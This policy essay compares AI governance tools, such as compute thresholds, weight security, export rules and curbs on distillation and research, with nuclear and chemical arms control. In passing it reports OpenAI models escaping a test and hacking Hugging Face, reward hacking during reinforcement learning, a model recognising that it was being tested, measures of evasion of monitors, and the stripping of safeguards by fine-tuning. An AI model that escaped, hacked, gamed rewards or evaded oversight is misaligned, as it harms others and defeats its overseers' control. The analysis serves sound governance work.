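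Computation leaves no material for an inspector to weigh, so the draft also restricts chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier example of a chip running at 40 per cent of its peak, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and almost five years to reach 10^24. The limit on cluster size therefore reinforces the limit on training, as long as 10^24 operations remains the right threshold for the ban.

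A large data centre with 100,000 chips could complete a prohibited training run of 10^24 operations in about seven hours, whereas the IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon components takes seven to ten days. Monthly inspections would be too infrequent to catch such a run in time. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices to go inside them.

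### How long 10^26 operations takes

The time that a run needs is its training compute divided by the combined speed of the chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10,000 chips reach 10^26 in about 290 days, and 100,000 chips do it in about 29. Now suppose that better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given level of ability by g every year. After t years,

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

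If g = 6, two years of progress reduce the compute requirement by a factor of 36. A model that initially took 10^26 operations to train would then take about 2.8 × 10^24, which 10,000 chips can complete in about eight days.

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on one scale of ability. They then compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each of which shared one training recipe, to see how much ability extra compute buys. Whatever improvement remained over time they attributed to better algorithms and data:

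ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimated average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about six. On the same scale, the best models improved by 0.55 a year in total, so better algorithms accounted for a little over half the gain.

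The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because k differs between the three families. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no progress) to 50, and a central figure of 9 when they follow the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of 3. The table applies these rates over two years to a model that originally took 10^26 operations to train.

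| Annual improvement | Compute needed after two years | Time with 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 289 days | 28,900 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 32 days | 3,200 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days | 800 |
| 9 times | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4 days | 360 |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^22 | 3 hours | 12 |

The last column matters most for detecting a secret run. At 700 watts per chip, 28,900 chips draw about 20 megawatts before cooling, while 800 draw just over half a megawatt, which many ordinary commercial buildings could supply.

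The calculation assumes that the chips neither break down nor get faster. Faster chips would shorten every time in the table. It also assumes that the cheat knows the best methods, which is doubtful if companies keep them secret, and that progress is equally fast at every scale, which is probably wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help large runs much more than small ones. He gives an invented example in which a new design saves about 10 per cent at 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If many innovations work this way, the compute needed for a given ability may fall more slowly as the runs get smaller. The table also leaves out a developer's experiments before its final run, which can use a great deal of compute.

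### Why 8 kilograms lasts longer

Knowledge reduces the amount of plutonium needed too, since an expert can make the same bomb with about half as much as a novice. But half a century of better weapons design has not changed plutonium's physical properties, and below a certain amount no design will work. Nobody knows the equivalent minimum amount of compute for training an AI model.

Critics of the IAEA's 8 kg significant quantity for plutonium want to cut it by a factor of eight. Algorithmic progress at a sixfold annual rate would make a compute threshold too high by the same factor in 14 months. Even a compute threshold that was exactly right in 2024 would be wrong by 2026, whereas any error in the plutonium figure chosen in 1977 would be the same size today.

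A kilogram is also a better unit than an operation. Chips can work with numbers in different formats, and an 8-bit number is less precise than a 16-bit one but quicker to process. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that older Nvidia chips perform about twice as many operations a second in the 8-bit format as in the 16-bit one, and the company's new Rubin chips 4.4 times as many. California's law counts all operations equally, whatever the format. A developer might therefore go over the threshold by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, without training a better model, or drop below it by switching back.

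The two numbers also measure different things. A significant quantity is an amount of material that inspectors can look for. A training-compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, counts computation that has already happened, so there is no stockpile to find, and an outsider has to reconstruct the total from chips, electricity and time.

### Capable models below the threshold

Outsiders have not been very good at estimating training compute. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published internal measurements showing that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. These included some that were among the most capable in the world when they came out. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, added that people generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute,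 according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the initial training, backslashN notes, so Anthropic has not simply left out part of the total. Nesov had guessed that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26. He now thinks some of them probably took less than 10^26, which would make his guess at least three times too high. He also cautions that "most" allows for the strongest Claude models to have used more. That is a fair reading, so Anthropic may well come under California's law because of one or two very large models, but the law would not require it to publish reports on the others.

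A fixed threshold of 10^26 therefore already misses some of the models that legislators wanted to cover, and it could miss more. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the post, reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the forefront without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. He thinks this is possible because algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains.

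In 2026, models belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not apply. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10^26 threshold, but the law also defines a reportable incident narrowly, so a lower threshold might not have been enough. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack.

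This is worse news for treaties than for disclosure laws. backslashN argues that plans to slow AI by monitoring large clusters depend on small clusters being harmless, and that this may soon stop being true. Another commenter thought that secret projects would be easier than planners had supposed, and that an international pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He estimated that matching Anthropic's Fable 5 model would take about 10^26 operations, even with the latest threefold gain in efficiency. These are guesses by well-informed amateurs, but governments have little better evidence while companies keep the numbers secret.

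### What Kaplan would measure

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In November, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

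Loss falls when algorithms improve as well as when training runs get bigger, which gives it an advantage over compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who called loss a much better guide than compute alone for this reason. Loss can also change very fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

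Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models show how much this omission matters. The ability scores below come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
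| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scores 12 points higher.

Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers do not pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that somebody could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be misleadingly high. They still think limits on loss would do some good as one measure among several.

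Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of automated exercises in this stage, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. Four recent Claude models went through the same training after pretraining, and the larger ones behaved better in the company's tests, with misconduct scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is thin evidence, and Kaplan concedes that the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

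He proposes to keep loss as an early warning and to add several other measurements, as 机器之心 sets out:

- the overall ability of the finished model on a broad index;
- how well it can evade the systems that monitor it;
- how much AI speeds up the company's own research, and how much of that work still involves people.

Independent evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to its staff's, and could test models the public has never seen. A company might also wait some days before letting a new model do AI research.

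These measurements follow the danger more closely than a count of operations does. But to carry them out, a rival government would need the finished model or somebody it trusted inside the company. It can estimate the size of a cluster before training begins, from a satellite image and a power bill. This is largely why compute thresholds have survived so much criticism.

### Splitting a run, running a model for longer, and distillation

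Splitting a training run between several sites does not change the legal total, because these laws count operations wherever they take place, but it makes the total harder for anyone else to determine. Under the draft treaty, fifty separate clusters of 16 chips would each be small enough to avoid monitoring. Together they would hold 800 chips, which in the worked example could do in 100 days the training that once took 28,900 chips. A developer evading the treaty would still have to link the clusters over ordinary networks, which slows training, and developers have so far demonstrated such training only for fairly small models.

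Splitting a training run between owners also creates a legal problem. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publish it, and another could add 2 × 10^25. California's law covers changes that a developer makes to an earlier model, but regulators would have to know the model's history to add the two amounts together.

Training-compute thresholds do not count the computation used to run a model. Models often do better on hard problems when they work through many more steps before answering, and a company can run many copies at once. In 100 days, a cluster of 10,000 chips could perform 3.5 × 10^25 operations running a finished model. Scher and colleagues identify this kind of scaling as a threat to their treaty. They argue that governments have to act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, because controls on use would have to be much more intrusive.

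Distillation means training a new model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. The student may need relatively little compute because it benefits from the work that went into the teacher. If the teacher took 10^26 operations to train and the student took 5 × 10^24, the student would fall under both legal thresholds, yet it might be far more capable than other models of its size. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress because the compute used in a distilled model's final training run is a poor measure of the total work behind it.

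The EU's AI Act partly addresses this. Its preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so a company that distils its own model should include the computation used to generate the answers. However, that amount may be tiny compared with what was used to train the original model, and a company that copies a competitor's model cannot know how much computation the competitor used. Nuclear accountants have no equivalent problem because plutonium cannot be copied.

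### Lower, moving and provisional thresholds

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic supported SB 53 with 10^26 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has argued for 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect his own company more than most, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although a lower threshold would also burden smaller competitors.

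David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, makes that objection. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted his warning that a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". By late November he was estimating that the leading models used about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure a few days later weakened that comparison, at least for most of its own models. His point about start-ups is stronger. At the speed in the worked example, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many young companies can raise that much, and chips keep getting cheaper. A revenue test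 like California's would exempt most of these companies.

Lowering the threshold tenfold also helps only briefly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, the new threshold is as outdated after 15 months as the old one was when legislators replaced it.

Legislators could instead write the decline into the law. A threshold that started at 10^26 operations and fell sixfold a year would reach 7.7 × 10^22 after four years, which 16 of today's chips could perform in under five months. By then the law would cover a great many universities and small firms. It would also depend on a rate of improvement that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. If the law assumed a threefold annual improvement and the true figure was six, the threshold would be four times too high after two years.

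Sacks and Anthropic are partly arguing about different things. A threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to regulate only the few companies at the forefront should usually rise as their training runs get bigger. A single number cannot do both for long, and the laws are rather unclear about which purpose they are meant to serve.

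Scher and colleagues propose a more radical answer, slowing algorithmic progress. Their treaty would restrict research that makes general AI models more capable, and inspectors would check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods. This would make a compute threshold more like the significant quantity of 8 kg for plutonium. It would also mean policing what scientists study, and Scher and colleagues accept that one breakthrough could undo years of stability. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold on its own.

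Revising the thresholds regularly is less drastic. The European Commission can change its threshold without passing a new act, and California's technology department has to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the state's definitions need updating. Officials would have to act quickly, though. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took twenty months to list the Novichok agents, and at a sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about twentyfold in that time. The draft treaty gives a small council, initially just the United States and China, the power to revise its thresholds, so that few countries have to agree.

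A compute threshold is most defensible as a first filter that prompts a closer look at models above it without implying that those below it are safe. The EU comes closest to this approach because it can designate a capable model of any size. Without such a power, a threshold becomes the kind of safe harbour that Western delegations rejected in the biological weapons talks, and developers will design models to fit just under it.

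Even a first filter has to catch most dangerous cases, and Kaplan's evidence suggests that the size of a single training run is becoming a less reliable way to identify them. The total number of chips a company controls may be a better trigger. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. A laboratory that never trains a model above 10^26 operations may still need an enormous stock of chips to work out how to train with so little compute.

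## Model weights and technical knowledge

Counting chips and operations helps governments only while a developer is training a model. When training ends, the developer has a file of weights and a staff who know how to train another model. Other people can acquire the weights or the knowledge without the developer losing either, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

### Why a count of copies proves nothing

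Suppose a company declares that it holds 40 copies of a model's weights. An inspector could draw up a balance like the one for chips:

missing copies = (opening copies + new copies − deleted copies) − copies found

If an engineer secretly copies the file to a portable drive and takes it home, the inspector still finds all 40, and the result is zero. A nuclear balance works because 8 kg of plutonium can't be stolen and still be in the store. Deletions are just as hard to check. OPCW inspectors can watch a furnace burn a tonne of mustard gas and know that it is gone, but a company that wipes a server in front of an inspector may have another copy elsewhere.

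A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, because he can duplicate it. Once a copy is on the internet, nobody can recall it. In early 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week people outside that group were downloading them. RAND (2024), an American research institute's framework for protecting weights, reports at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

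### Comparisons with plutonium, germs and bomb designs

Stealing model weights, like stealing plutonium, spares the thief the expense of producing them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. The comparison fails because stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, while weights can be copied with the originals left in place. Plutonium also keeps its value for centuries, while a two-year-old model is usually far behind the best. But a model that can help somebody make a dangerous virus will still be able to do so when better models exist.

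A pathogen culture is a closer match to model weights, since a laboratory can grow a large stock from a stolen sample without removing the original. Weights are even easier to copy, because a file needs no growth medium and the copies are identical. But using them requires expensive chips, while bacteria grow in cheap broth. One Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a thief would need at least 25 of them, worth about $750,000, just to hold a two-terabyte model with a trillion weights. If engineers compressed the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, the model would fit on seven chips, fewer than the 16 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring. Chip controls can therefore limit how many people a stolen model serves at once, but they may not stop a small group from using it.

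Bomb designs are information too, and they have leaked before. Libya bought drawings of a nuclear weapon from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. The drawings showed how to build a weapon from material Libya didn't have. Model weights are more like a finished machine, and the chips needed to run them are on general sale in much of the world.

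### Guarding the file

Governments and companies can still control who can access the weights and how data leaves the facilities that store them. RAND's framework sets out five security levels, based on interviews with 32 experts and a review of past attacks.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | All copies on a limited number of monitored systems |
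| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying harder; several people must approve sensitive access |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; a log of everyone who enters |
| 5 | The strongest states in most of their top-priority operations | Storage with no outside connection; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers of security |

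The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed about the rest. Some thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND considered level 5 impossible to reach in 2024.

Limits on outgoing data exploit the one way in which weights are awkward to steal, their size:

time to copy = size of the file ÷ rate of outgoing data

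Copying two terabytes of model weights out of a network takes 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second. At a megabyte a second it takes 23 days, or about six if the file is compressed to a quarter of its size, which gives a security team time to notice. A thief might send so little at a time that it passed for ordinary traffic, much as a state might take 150 grams of plutonium a week. But at 10 kilobytes a second the full file would take more than six years, by which time the model would be obsolete. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over limits on transfer speed, and some thought they would fail and also get in the way of legitimate work. Servers that handle customers' requests have to send out a lot of data, and a network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

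Anthropic adopted the idea in May 2025, when it tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model. The company's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. Anthropic expected eventually to make the limits low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before being detected. It was mainly guarding against criminals and other attackers without government backing. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on LessWrong, quotes the company's policy as excluding employees recruited by a foreign state from its scope.

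Progress since then has been modest. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December that both companies are at or just below level 3. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that companies should not aim for level 5, because keeping out the strongest states could take years and would require removing many of the foreign researchers on whom the companies depend. It proposes aiming only to stop terrorists and ideological insiders. It also suggests that companies announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not they do, so that a thief would be afraid to use the weights.

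Access logs and sealed rooms resemble the seals and cameras that give nuclear inspectors continuity of knowledge. If that continuity is broken, nuclear inspectors can find the plutonium and measure it again. An international inspector who discovers a two-day gap in an access log cannot resolve the doubt by measuring the file, because it will look the same whether or not somebody copied it. RAND's levels protect a company from thieves, but a government that wanted to misuse a model on its own territory could order the company to hand it over.

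### The export rule that never took effect

In January 2025 the United States tried to control the export of model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out licence requirements for exporting the weights of closed models, whose developers do not release them, if the models were trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to the law firm Steptoe's briefing *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, these would have been the first export controls on model weights.

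Officials would have started from a presumption of refusal for every licence application (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could move their own weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

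Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. So was any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had exceeded 10^26 operations. This was sensible, since licensing a model weaker than a free download would protect nobody. But each time a developer anywhere released a stronger open model, more closed models would become exempt. According to measurements Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published in December 2026, most of the Claude models released that year would also have fallen below the threshold.

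The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two reasons: the rule burdened American companies, and it offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Both complaints applied at least as much to the limits on chips as to those on weights, which the announcement did not discuss separately. The Bureau promised a replacement and told enforcement officers not to enforce the old rule in the meantime.

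### Open-weight models

The strongest open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the best closed ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that researchers believe these models are closing the gap between China and the United States in AI. If the lag stays this short, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could be available to download within a year, however well the company protects that model's weights.

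Once people download a model, its developer can't see what they ask it or cut off a user who is planning an attack, and users can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the public release of such a model more dangerous than its theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to make biological weapons. They want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Unlike a limit on compute, this rule would require someone to test what a model can do before its release.

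Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models may make matters worse. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs, so an open model may be the only affordable way for other countries to run AI under their own control. If governments restrict these models, he expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unofficial copies and foreign providers, where nobody can audit how they use AI. He also points out that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. Researchers removed the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model by retraining it on ten harmful examples through the company's service, for less than 20 cents.

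Gomes's evidence that restrictions push people out of sight is rather indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. The smuggling case concerns hardware, and the survey mostly concerns employees ignoring office rules. The retraining example partly counts against him, because OpenAI can inspect the examples that customers upload and close their accounts, which nobody can do with a downloaded file. He is more convincing when he says that one country can't stop the spread of files that developers in another country keep publishing, since an American ban would leave the Chinese models available.

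He would instead build safeguards into new chips. These chips would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered machines, and lose some functions if they failed to check in. This would preserve wide access, but much of the technology is unfinished, and chips already in use would continue to run any file for years.

American officials have so far been reluctant to restrict open models. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the Commerce Department's NTIA, followed a public consultation on the risks and benefits. It recommended gathering evidence for now rather than imposing restrictions. The argument has continued, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #78* an open letter published that summer on the importance of open-weight models.

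### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, bypasses custody of the weights because it works without taking them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer were 750 words long, the total would be around 70 gigabytes of text, less than a twentieth of the size of a two-terabyte model. Spread over thousands of accounts, those exchanges would look much like ordinary customer traffic.

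That September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that they accused six firms based in China of using distillation to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main American model families. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that distillation can also reveal how a model reasons.

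Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since developers everywhere distil their own models and the practice isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. The American complaint about fraudulent accounts is stronger than the complaint about distillation itself.

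How much China has gained this way is uncertain. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely, since training a student model still takes good engineers and a lot of chips.

RAND recommends limiting how many answers a customer can get with one login. Companies can also look for suspiciously systematic questions across groups of accounts, since a single account may look innocent on its own. But a schoolteacher and a rival developer may ask the same thing, so the company has to infer a purpose from a pattern of purchases, much as the authorities do with dual-use chemicals.

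### Nuclear secrets from birth

The United States tried early on to control nuclear knowledge as well as nuclear material. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of fissile material is "restricted data" from the moment it exists until officials release it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because, unlike most American secrets, it is secret without an official having to classify it. The government interprets the law as covering even a private citizen who works out such information from library books.

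The government took that reading to court in 1979. *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March. In September a local newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, the government dropped its case, and the article came out in November. No higher court ruled on whether the doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech.

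Secrecy had limits even before then. Between 1964 and 1967 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. A halt in publication can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

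### Skill that nobody wrote down

Bomb designs leaked easily, but few countries built bombs, mainly because fissile material was scarce. Some scholars also point to tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and can't fully put into words. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who had interviewed American weapons designers, argued that bomb-making depended so heavily on tacit knowledge that the ability to make bombs might be partly lost if the designers stopped work and trained no successors.

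Something similar happened on a small scale in the 2000s, when the United States needed to make more of a classified material, codenamed Fogbank, for an old type of warhead. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had made the material in the 1980s had retired or left. Engineers succeeded only after years of delay. The original process had depended on an impurity that the original workers didn't know was important.

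In the nuclear cases, the effects of missing skill are hard to separate from those of missing material. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949, but it needed much of the time in between to produce the plutonium.

Biological weapons are a cleaner test because the ingredients are cheap. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building in 1993, it harmed nobody, partly because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that even state programmes struggled to pass skills from one team to another. When the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan, written instructions weren't enough, and experienced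 staff had to go too.

AI models may weaken this barrier. On the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a 2025 written test of practical laboratory problems, expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent. In a laboratory trial that summer by the research group Active Site, 153 beginners attempted tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI help completed the core tasks, against 7 per cent of those with only the internet. The trial is evidence that hands-on skill matters, but it is weaker evidence that the need for such skill will continue to protect anyone, because models have improved a great deal since.

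### Do algorithmic ideas need the same skill?

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report based partly on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, considers how companies could protect the ideas behind their models. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its ideas are also in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some ideas are short enough to mention in a casual conversation at a party, and the central idea of the transformer could have leaked that way. The report identifies 44 ways ideas can leak, and its experts thought those involving careless or dishonest staff were feasible for almost any attacker.

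A thief who steals a model's weights can use that model at once but learns only part of how to build the next one. Stealing the ideas behind it would help him improve every model he trains afterwards, provided he has the chips, data and engineers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how much good ideas can achieve and how much hardware they still require. It came close to matching leading American models with about a tenth of the computing, and reported spending only $5.6 million on the final training run of one model. That figure left out its earlier research and experiments, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

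AI development also involves tacit skill. Some methods take tens of thousands of lines of code, and engineers learn from experience how to keep thousands of chips working together and when a failing run is worth saving. This probably slows newcomers, but it is a weaker barrier than in biology, because a person has to carry out a laboratory protocol by hand, while a computer carries out the steps of a training program. Copying the program therefore also copies much of its developers' skill. Failed experiments also use only computing time and can be repeated overnight.

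Models are now taking over some of the remaining skilled work. They write much of the code at the leading companies and can explain, correct and adapt a training method for somebody who has never used it. Someone who steals such a model can also use it to help build the next one. RAND's older distinction between stealing a product and stealing the ability to make it is therefore becoming less clear, although even a very good model can't supply chips the thief lacks.

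Secrecy would mostly delay the spread of technical methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a secret method that halves it again gives its holder a lead of roughly eight months, or less if a rival finds the same method independently. Outsiders can also sometimes guess a method from a product. For example, once a company sells a model that visibly works through a problem before answering, its competitors know that the approach is worth trying.

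### Proposals to restrict AI research

Companies can restrict research by keeping their own work secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of security for ideas to match those for weights. The main difference is that, to protect ideas, companies would divide staff into compartments so that few people know everything. The third level is demanding but familiar to defence contractors. At the fourth, researchers would face strict rules on foreign travel and have to report personal relationships. At the fifth, they could not work from home on protected ideas and might have to live on site, as scientists did at Los Alamos. Under this proposal, each company would decide whether its ideas justify these measures.

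Governments could go further and apply something like the born-secret rule to AI, classifying certain training methods no matter who discovered them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is broader still and would restrict research into making general AI more capable, even if the researchers meant to publish it.

The first objection is that secrecy would restrict free inquiry. The born-secret rule covers a narrow subject with few civil uses, and it still led to a dispute over a magazine article. But AI research overlaps with statistics, linguistics, brain science and ordinary programming. In the 1990s the American government tried to stop a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, from publishing encryption software without an export licence, and a federal judge ruled that computer code is speech protected by the constitution. A ban on publishing training code would face the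 same argument in an American court. Secrecy would also make it harder for outside scientists to check companies' claims about their models.

Officials would also have trouble separating dangerous research from useful safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer, began partly as research on making AI do what people want. It also made chatbots far more useful, which helped start the current commercial race. An official reviewing the research in 2017 might reasonably have approved it as safety work or banned it as a step towards more powerful AI.

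Supporters can reply that scientists have accepted limits before. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Most laboratories observed it until the following year, when researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions. But the pause was short, it covered only a few kinds of experiment, and the people who observed it had proposed it themselves. An open-ended ban on improving a product that earns billions would need much stronger enforcement.

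That enforcement would be difficult. An idea gives off no radiation and can start in a notebook, so inspectors would have to interview researchers, read their messages and encourage colleagues to report them. Democracies would find that hard to accept, and a government running a secret programme could tell its researchers to lie. Inspectors wouldn't need to catch every theorist, though, because researchers usually have to test whether an idea still works in a large model. That takes many chips, which inspectors can look for. This check would be much less effective against techniques that improve a finished model using few chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such techniques could let small teams, or even individuals, add abilities to an open-weight model without the computing needed to train one from scratch.

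## Purpose-based prohibitions for AI

Inspectors can't keep useful accounts of files and ideas, so governments could instead ban the use of AI for certain purposes, whatever equipment someone owns. The chemical and biological weapons conventions already take this approach, and both apply regardless of how the maker learned to produce the weapon.

### Weapons made with a model's help

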